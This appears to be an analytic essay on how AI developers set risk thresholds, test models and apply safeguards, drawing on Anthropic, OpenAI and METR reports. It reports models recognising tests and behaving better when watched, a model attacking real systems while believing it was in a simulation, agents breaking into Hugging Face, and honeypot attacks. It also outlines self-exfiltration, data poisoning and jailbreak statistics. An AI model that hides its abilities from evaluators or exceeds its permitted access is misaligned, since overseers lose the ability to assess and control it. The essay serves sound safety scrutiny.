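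The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which the growth of computing power slows sharply but AI tools make up the difference, so overall progress continues at its old rate. Progress would be much slower without the tools, but Anthropic says this case would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. That makes sense for a threshold about acceleration, but it would make less sense for a general measure of how much the company depends on its models, since the tools would be doing a great deal of the research. The case could fall under Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI that people rely on heavily.

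According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems. Anthropic said this had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's clearest tests could no longer measure improvements because the models already scored near the top.

OpenAI's comparable threshold for self-improvement, called Critical, sets a far higher bar for speed. A model reaches it by causing a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or by being a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI's High threshold is much lower and requires only that the model help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. If progress at a laboratory were three times as fast as before, Anthropic could therefore find its threshold crossed while OpenAI found only High crossed.

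thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the August report a moderately positive update overall because Anthropic disclosed information, some of it alarming, that it did not have to. The disclosure matters for thresholds in particular. Readers who know both the old and the new wording can ask whether a model failed to cross a line or the line moved.

### Whether a tolerance should be a number

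The case for numerical tolerances has five premises:

1. A company that releases a model with a dangerous ability accepts some risk, because no safeguard stops every attack.
2. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.
3. Words such as "low" don't settle how likely it is. One reader may take "low" to mean one chance in a hundred, and another one in a million.
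4. Most of the people at risk are outside the company, so they should be able to examine the limit and object to it.
5. They can do this properly only if the limit includes a number for the probability.

A developer should publish a numerical limit on the risk it will accept. Campos and colleagues would prefer numbers for both probability and severity, but for now they accept a numerical probability paired with a harm described in words. For example, a developer could set a 10 percent yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should eventually set such limits, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one plane.

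The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute. Outsiders can object to a threshold stated in words, for instance by arguing that a company should stop when a model helps novices at all, but they can't tell whether two such thresholds are equally strict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that a number also makes it easier to notice when a company relaxes its limit. A company can change what it means by "acceptable" without changing the text, whereas anyone can see a limit change from 0.001 to 0.01.

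The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. In the worked example, the number of would-be attackers, the increase in the share of them able to attack, and their chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower. The result would then range from 0.0001 attacks a year, which is within the tolerance without safeguards, to 100 a year, which would require safeguards that stop 99.999 percent of such use. A company that wanted to release its model could pick convenient values and present the result as science. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to risks is difficult with current methods. Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists of tests and safeguards and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low.

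Campos and colleagues argue that developers already set a risk tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and that most outsiders can't work out what it is. If the estimates in the example are right, a company that releases the model with filters that stop 90 percent of such use accepts 0.01 attacks a year, whatever it writes in its framework about "minimising" risk.

This reply only partly succeeds. The choice of filters implies a tolerance of 0.01 only if someone knows the other numbers, and if those are uncertain by a factor of a thousand in each direction, so is the implied tolerance. The company may have no definite number in mind. Still, the objection is only about measuring the risk. A company can decide without any data on attackers that it will accept at most one extra mass-casualty attack in a thousand years. It does need data to show that it has stayed within that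 limit, but it can give its estimate as a range and say which end it used for the decision, so that readers would know if it used the low end.

Using the high end of a range as wide as the one above would also be a problem, because almost no model with a relevant ability could be released, including many that would do no harm. A regulator could choose a point in between, for example by requiring a company to be 90 percent confident that the true risk is below the limit. That choice also involves a value judgement, but other people can see it and argue about it.

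### A model no worse than its rivals

Suppose five companies offer models that give attackers the same dangerous help, with equally weak filters. Together the models add 0.1 attacks a year, a hundred times the tolerance in the worked example. A sixth company now wants to release an equivalent model.

The sixth model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what already exists, is close to zero because anyone who would misuse it could use one of the other five. Its *absolute risk*, the risk it poses after safeguards regardless of what other models make possible, is 0.1 because it would enable the same attacks if it were the only model available.

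Each of the other five companies can make the same argument, because if one withdraws its model, attackers move to the other four and the risk stays at 0.1. Every company can therefore truthfully report that it adds almost no risk, while the public faces a hundred times the risk it was supposed to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several developers measure risk relative to competitors and that this could weaken standards across the industry.

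The marginal argument is still relevant to the sixth company's decision. If staying out of the market would prevent no attacks, then preventing attacks is not a reason to stay out, and the company may have good uses for its model. But that premise may be false. A model that is slightly more reliable, cheaper or available in more countries may help attackers whom the other five didn't. Attackers can also use a second model to check the first one's answers. And if the five competitors improve their filters next year, the sixth model becomes the one attackers use.

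Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems pose relatively lower risks given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is questionable, because competitors could add safeguards and governments could require them. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total. If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on the marginal argument to go ahead, its report must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how this affected the decision. In that case, it must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

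This is a reasonable way to handle the case, as long as readers don't mistake a justified release for an acceptable risk. The sixth company might be justified in releasing its model, but it couldn't call the risk acceptable, because 0.1 is still a hundred times the limit. Campos and colleagues apply that limit to the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, so six companies can't each use all of it.

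The choice of baseline can also keep competitors' models out of the calculation. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new weapons. With a fixed baseline, the sixth model would cross the threshold no matter how many similar models were already on the market. Some frameworks let a company loosen its safeguards when a competitor releases a dangerous model without them, which can cancel much of the benefit of a fixed baseline.

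### Safety margins and thresholds that nobody can rule out

A safety margin is the gap between the point where a company acts and the point where it thinks the danger begins. If a test score of 60 percent corresponds to the dangerous ability, the company might act at 45 percent. The margin allows for tests that understate the model's abilities and for improvements between tests. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, because better tools and methods can make the same model more capable.

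Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. With that buffer, a company that tests after every fourfold increase will test again before it reaches the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024. The number had made the policy look more precise than the science behind it. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence.

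A company can also treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that a model has reached it. OpenAI says it has done this out of caution, without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof, so an unclear result leads to more safeguards instead of a release without them.

The worked example shows why this is less cautious than it sounds. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has the dangerous ability. Without safeguards, the expected number of extra attacks is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 a year, which is still twenty times the tolerance. To release the model without safeguards, the company would have to be at least 99 percent sure that it lacks the ability. A tolerance therefore also determines how sure a company must be before it can claim to have ruled out a dangerous ability, and most frameworks leave that level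 of certainty vague.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the threshold requires. An unnecessary filter may annoy biology students and slow some legitimate research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so an inconclusive test could stop its most important project. That gives the company much more reason than a filter would to decide that it has ruled the ability out.

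Developers sometimes act on doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold without declaring it crossed. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is roughly what crossing the threshold would have required.

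If Anthropic treated thresholds as crossed whenever it couldn't rule them out, its finding that its models "may" give threat actors significant help would have triggered the old version of CB-2. Under the new version, it would have to rule out only that a model can replace a world-leading specialist, so it could remain uncertain about lesser help without having to strengthen its safeguards.

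## Testing a model against the thresholds

After a developer defines a threshold, it has to test whether a model has reached it. The most realistic tests, such as a laboratory trial with 150 participants, are slow and expensive. Testers therefore start with cheap automated tests, such as textbook questions about viruses, and move on to more expensive ones only if the model does well. The table shows the usual order for a threshold such as helping novices make a known biological weapon.

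| Stage | What testers do | What the result can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Put hundreds of questions or tasks to the model and let a program score the answers | A clear failure can rule the threshold out; a high score only means that more testing is needed |
| Expert red-teaming | Have virologists work with the model for days and judge whether its advice would succeed | Experts find errors and abilities that a program misses, but only in the areas they try |
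| Trials with people | Assign novices at random to work with or without the model, and count who succeeds | A trial measures real help, but only for the people, tasks and models in it |
| Outside evaluation | Let testers from another organisation run their own tests or check the company's reasoning | Outsiders can find mistakes the company missed or preferred to overlook, if they have enough access |

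Someone in the company must then judge all the evidence together. The results often conflict, and none of them matches the wording of the threshold exactly.

A quick test can rule out that a model has reached a threshold only if it covers an ability that the dangerous task requires. For example, a model that can't follow a laboratory protocol can't guide a novice through one. Failing chess problems wouldn't show whether the model could help a novice work with viruses.

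### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model breaks into a well-defended test server once, it has the ability to do so, even if its other attempts failed. If it never succeeds, it may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool, misread the instructions or refused because the request looked harmful. A test score is therefore normally a lower bound on what the model can do.

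Elicitation means ruling out these other explanations. Testers give the model the tools an attacker would have, reword the instructions, allow more computing time and let it try repeatedly. They may also train it briefly on similar tasks, or use a version that its developer hasn't trained to refuse. Any of these steps can raise the score considerably. Product safeguards also must not interfere with the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about the model GPT-6 Astra, reports cyber results from the version with the wider access that OpenAI plans to give to defenders, because the default version would have refused some of the work.

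A developer that puts little effort into elicitation gets a low score, which can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe. The EU Code therefore sets a likely attacker's effort as the minimum. Even a conscientious team can miss capabilities that users later find, because it has only a few weeks to test before release, while users have months or years afterwards.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability. A model can score well because the answers were in its training data, or because the test leaves out the hard part, such as an administrator who notices the intrusion. A score is a lower bound on ability only for what the model actually did under the test conditions.

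### What fifty failures prove

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a complete cyberattack 50 times, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

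A model that succeeds in almost 6 percent of its attempts would still fail all 50 runs one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of runs approximates that success rate, giving 3/50, or 6 percent.

Whether 6 percent matters depends on how often an attacker can try. Someone attacking software can often run a model again at little cost. At a success rate of 5.8 percent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1 percent, testers would need 299 runs without a success, and for 0.1 percent about 3,000. That many runs may be practical for a task that takes the model two minutes, but much less so for one that takes two days.

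The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the 50 runs consist of ten attempts at each of five tasks, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The testers have then learned only as much as they would from five runs, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 45 percent on the model's success rate at similar tasks. If a tool crashed in all 50 runs, the testers have learned nothing about what the model can do with a working tool, and more runs with the same fault wouldn't help.

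### A laboratory trial with novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help people do laboratory work, which written tests can't show. They had 153 novices attempt biology laboratory tasks. One group used AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

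If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent roughly four people in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95 percent interval for the effect of AI, from lowering the share of novices who finish by nine percentage points to raising it by six. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled that share, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless.

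Success on individual tasks is more informative, because many more people complete one task than the whole sequence. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have helped somewhat, or they may have reduced success by about a quarter. The trial's most useful result is that a tenfold improvement on a typical task is very unlikely.

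A trial of this size can't settle whether a model meets a strict threshold. In the invented example from the discussion of risk tolerance, a model became dangerous when it raised the share of able attackers by one percentage point. Researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 6.6 to 7.6 percent. A company that acts only on statistically significant results from trials of this size would miss nearly every effect that small.

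The trial is even weaker evidence about today's models. Developers had released stronger ones before the results appeared, and users have since had more practice in getting good answers from them. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for known weapons doesn't contradict the trial, because that model came later. The trial's baseline also differs from the one in OpenAI's biological threshold, which compares a model with the tools of 2021. Hong and colleagues could only give their control group the internet of 2025.

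The trial is still a good reason to be careful with written tests, because models of that period already did well on biology questions, yet few of the people who used them finished the laboratory work. Researchers can also use such trials to calibrate cheaper written tests. If they know how much an older model helped people and what it scored on a written test, they have at least one data point for relating scores to actual help. This makes a new model's score slightly easier to interpret, although the relationship could change as models improve.

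### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI went through most of this sequence with Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High threshold.

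In response to this uncertainty, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, and to recommend security controls to outside partners who would run the riskier evaluations. Containment matters in such tests because a model that is good at breaking into systems may break out of the one it is running in.

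OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training, a problem known as contamination. It therefore built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently than those in the original test. On these, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and needed far less text to do so. During the test it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which was evidence that it could find new flaws, a more dangerous ability than exploiting known ones.

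Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

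The final step required judgement. The threshold requires attacks on unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies that the model carries out from a high-level goal alone. The examples in the announcement involve a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, which is a small sample of critical systems. OpenAI also wrote that Astra can do this without a person guiding each step, which is a weaker condition than no human intervention. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that three targets aren't many and that experts led the tests. OpenAI instead generalised from the examples, which seems right because a model that can break into a hardened browser can probably also break into much of the software that is less carefully defended.

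One can also be suspicious of the designation for the opposite reason, since a company gains publicity from announcing that its model is dangerously capable, and OpenAI both ran the tests and judged the results. But OpenAI also put itself at a disadvantage by delaying parts of the model's development and release. Some of the evidence can also be checked. OpenAI said it was reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, who can tell whether the flaws are real.

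### How test results support Anthropic's claims

A designation is a yes-or-no judgment about one threshold. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report instead uses test results as evidence for an argument about how much risk remains. The report, published on 14 August, covers models up to 15 July, including two internal models it calls Model 1 and Model 2.

In the section on misaligned AI, Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds, as thezvi explains in a long commentary. Misalignment can be known to the company. It can be unknown and pervasive, so that it appears across a broad range of situations, or unknown and dependent on a particular context. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

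risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Most of the report's eight claims each concern one of these factors. Claim 3, for example, is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which concerns its probability. Claim 6 is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it, which concerns the last factor.

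Test results matter most for Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence is that the models do poorly when testers ask them to reason without writing the steps down, leave things out of their written reasoning, or disguise their actions. If a model can't do these things when asked, it probably can't do them to deceive someone. The company's alignment tests are then easier to trust, and monitors are more likely to catch a model that misbehaves.

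Several other claims rely on the claim that the models have no covert abilities, and Anthropic concedes that many of them would fail without it. Multiplying small risk estimates gives a reassuring result only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of severe, pervasive misalignment is 1 percent and safeguards would fail to prevent 10 percent of the harm. The product is 0.001. If the models do have covert abilities, tests are more likely to have missed the misalignment and monitors to miss its effects, so the figures might be 10 percent and 90 percent. The product would then be 0.09, ninety times as high.

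thezvi accepts Claim 1 for now but rejects Claim 6. If misalignment is pervasive and the company still doesn't know about it, the company's methods of detection have already failed, so it is odd to expect the same company to prevent the harm. Anthropic's wording allows for some of this, because "somewhat likely" is a weak claim.

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic lists eight, including the model planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself out of the company. thezvi objects that Anthropic designed its defences with these eight in mind, so success against them doesn't show how well the defences would work against others. A fairer test would use ways of causing harm that the people who built the defences had never seen, much as researchers test a model on questions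 they kept out of its training.

Anthropic's argument, taken claim by claim, would give a very low risk, but the company rated the risk as "low" because it had become less certain. It had rated the risk as "very low" in its previous report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for the change. This is a sensible use of evidence from outside the tests. If incidents show that a company's controls work less well than it thought, it should be less confident in the whole argument, even if every test score stays the same.

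The section on biological and chemical weapons contains a similar correction. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against weapons misuse had been off for eleven months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February self-assessment. The company had been wrong about one of its safeguards, and the models had not become more capable since February.

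### Models that recognise a test

Many of these results could make a model look safer than it is if the model can detect when it is being tested. It might perform below its full ability in a capability test, and act more carefully than usual in a test of behaviour.

Anthropic argues that a model's ability to recognise tests only partly undermines its tests of alignment. thezvi replies that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. The second point is the important one, as another invented example shows. In this example, there is a 2 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A harmless model passes the tests 99 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that can't recognise them passes 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. But if a dangerous model recognises most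 of the tests and so passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 1.8 percent, and the company learns almost nothing from the same score on the same tests.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, raised the same problem in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the assessment of the model's alignment.

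One of OpenAI's tests of Astra is hard to interpret for this reason. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI afterwards added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the honeypots in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did.

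Astra may respect limits better, as OpenAI believes, or it may be better at spotting a honeypot, and its behaviour in the test would look the same either way. Astra did solve some of the tasks legitimately, so it wasn't just refusing to take part. The number of tests also matters, because no attempts in 50 tests would leave room for a true rate of 6 percent, while no attempts in 1,000 would leave room for 0.3 percent. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions without cyber safeguards, which differ from normal use.

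A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic found that its models had attacked real systems during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. A follow-up letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, quotes Anthropic's account of one case. Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Testers usually worry that a model behaves well because it suspects a test, but here the suspicion seems to have removed a reason for restraint. A model may therefore sometimes behave worse in a simulation than it would if it knew the consequences were real.

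If models can recognise tests, the obvious remedy is to watch how they behave in real work. thezvi values monitored trial use inside the company for this reason, but doubts that Anthropic's monitoring is good enough. A company that relies on monitoring to make up for weak tests has to test the monitoring too. In the faulty evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records. According to the letter from Casar's office, the first incident was in April 2026, and the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

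### Tests that have become too easy

A test on which the best models score nearly perfectly can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. It also can no longer rule anything out, so it loses its main use as a low-effort first stage. OpenAI responded to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench by building a newer test and bringing in experts. Anthropic's clearest tests for automated AI research had the same problem, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal security blog, notes that the company kept its rating of this risk at "low" with noticeably less conviction.

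One replacement is to measure how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. On this measure, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, Mythos Preview 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 50.3 percent, according to thezvi. But on Anthropic's general index of capabilities, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and gave it fewer general skills. If so, the general index would understate the capabilities that matter for this threshold.

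Another approach is to measure the speed of progress, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on the company's index before and after October 2025. It found that the rate had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

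Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress, and the interval includes two, so the measurement alone can't show whether the company had crossed it. The answer also depends on how much of the extra speed came from AI. If AI accounted for 60 percent of it, for example, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.5 times as fast (1 + 0.6 × 0.9). Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, even with the same data.

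Staff estimates don't resolve this. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that translated directly into progress, the models would have improved far more than 1.9 times as fast. Employees may overestimate how much the tools help, and they may finish their own work sooner but still wait just as long for training runs.

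### What METR accepted and disputed

METR used this evidence to review the August report's section on automated research. It accepted that the risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which models are expected to cross some time before the danger becomes serious. But the disagreement matters in practice, because the need for outside review can depend on whether the threshold has been crossed.

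Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic later announced that it had met the threshold, which lends her view some support.

METR had objected to Anthropic's reasoning about automated research before. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the section on the subject did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR updated its review to cover them. An outside reviewer can be useful even when it agrees that the risk is low, because a company that reaches the right conclusion through a poor argument may reuse it for its next model.

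Readers can check METR's work only in part. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would give competitors a roadmap and worsen the risk METR was studying.

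That argument is serious, and it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. METR's terms somewhat limit the harm from withholding information. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. The public can't see the evidence but at least knows that it exists and that METR's conclusions rest on it.

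### The pledges to embed outside evaluators

METR reviewed the misalignment section on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto can do harm, though, if reviewers soften a criticism to get it published.

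In September 2026, Anthropic made a more ambitious promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for an industry slowdown in an essay on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported that month. Both companies also promised external auditors or evaluators by signing the White House accord.

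Anthropic published its terms for working with outside evaluators on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. By then it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

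METR largely fits this description. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

METR carried out the November assessment outside the new arrangement. McCandlish said the work began well before the pledge and was separate from it. METR spent about 11 weeks on the assessment, from mid-August to late October, using internal data and staff interviews. The assessment still suggests what better access can achieve, because METR's measure of acceleration included unreleased models that nobody outside the company could have tested.

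The size of the team is a more immediate problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replies that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. Six researchers who try to read every internal risk review, incident report and test result will have little time left to design their own tests. Krell wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' abilities.

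The comparison with banks also fails because METR's access depends on Anthropic's permission, which more staff wouldn't change. Bank examiners have legal powers, so a bank can't send them away when it dislikes their findings.

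## Safeguards and the risk that remains

When tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, or can't rule it out, the developer needs safeguards that keep the ability from leading to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sorts safeguards into three kinds.

*Containment* mostly means security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights, but it also includes stopping the model from copying itself out of the company. *Deployment measures* limit what people can do with the model in a product. *Assurance* is positive evidence that the model itself behaves safely, which a developer needs once containment and deployment measures are no longer enough.

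| Kind of safeguard | Examples | Main risk it answers | Where it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Few staff with access to the weights; test environments cut off from the internet | Theft of the model; a model that gets out of its environment | A paying customer who misuses the product |
| Deployment measures | Training the model to refuse; filters on requests and answers; monitoring of use; special access for vetted customers | Misuse by customers | A thief who has the weights and can strip the protections out |
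| Assurance | Tests of behaviour; study of the model's internal workings; a reasoned argument that it won't attempt harm | Loss of control | A person who deliberately retrains a well-behaved model |

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up containment and most deployment measures. It can still try to make the model itself less dangerous, but this is difficult. One method, "unlearning", removes harmful knowledge from a trained model, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that others can reverse it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the data before training seems to hold up better, especially against complex abilities such as help with weapons. But the datasets are so large that developers can't be sure they have caught everything.

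SaferAI's study found that measures against loss of control are the least developed. One reason is that they are harder to test. A company can test a filter by hiring people to attack it with much the same methods as real criminals, but it has no good stand-in for a model that hides its aims, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Companies have also required less of themselves in this area. In 2025 OpenAI classed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, so no result in those areas would have obliged it to add a safeguard.

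### How much gets through

Residual risk depends on how well the safeguards work, which tests of the model's abilities don't measure. Safeguards need separate tests in which skilled people try to get past them. Unskilled testers can miss flaws and make a safeguard look stronger than it is, just as poor elicitation can hide a model's dangerous capabilities.

The published results are sobering. Bengio and colleagues looked at "prompt injection", in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. For major models released up to July 2025, developers' own figures showed that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had a success rate of about 7 percent:

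1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

Safeguards can therefore stop 93 percent of attempts but only half of the attackers.

Because no safeguard stops everything, developers use several in sequence, a practice they call *defence in depth*. Bengio and colleagues compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. The layers are training, filters in the product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist or recover from harm. A laboratory supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous material would belong to the last layer.

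How much the layers help depends on whether they fail on the same attempts. In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model that has two layers of protection. The model's training makes it refuse harmful requests, and a separate filter checks its answers. Each layer stops 90 percent of attempts when testers try it alone. The share that gets past both is

share that beats the training × share of those that also beats the filter

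Of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the training. If the two layers fail independently, the filter stops 90 of those and 10 get through, or 1 percent of the total (0.1 × 0.1). If the same attempts defeat both layers, the filter stops none and all 100 get through, or 10 percent (0.1 × 1).

Separate tests of the training and the filter don't measure how much their failures overlap, because each layer scores 90 percent either way. The company has to run the attempts that beat the training against the filter. If 100 of 1,000 attempts beat the training and 40 of those also get past the filter, 4 percent of all attempts get past both layers. Some overlap is likely in practice, since developers may train both layers on the same known attacks, and an attacker who writes in an obscure language may confuse both.

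A safeguard also works only where it is switched on. Suppose a filter stops 99 percent of misuse in testing but runs on only 95 percent of the traffic. It then stops about 94 percent of misuse (0.99 × 0.95), so about 6 percent gets through instead of 1 percent. Anthropic had a gap of this kind when it ran no weapons filters on contractors' exchanges for eleven months, and better filters would not have closed it.

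Some failures are much worse than others, and the industry has no common way to compare them. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed one for *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft covers cyberattacks and gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Two scores measure severity, based on how much ability the attacker gains and how many kinds of attack the technique works for. The other two measure likelihood, based on how easy the technique is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

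The attacker's gain in ability matters most, because it limits the effect of the other scores. A jailbreak that any novice can look up doesn't rate highly if it unlocks only what existing tools already provide. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be a poor way to track residual risk over the years. The baseline of existing tools moves as models improve, so a jailbreak's rating could drop while it remains just as useful to criminals. The Forum warns that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless.

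### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had stolen a model, and no customer had misused one. OpenAI said in a technical report published that August that most of the activity came from a research prototype it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

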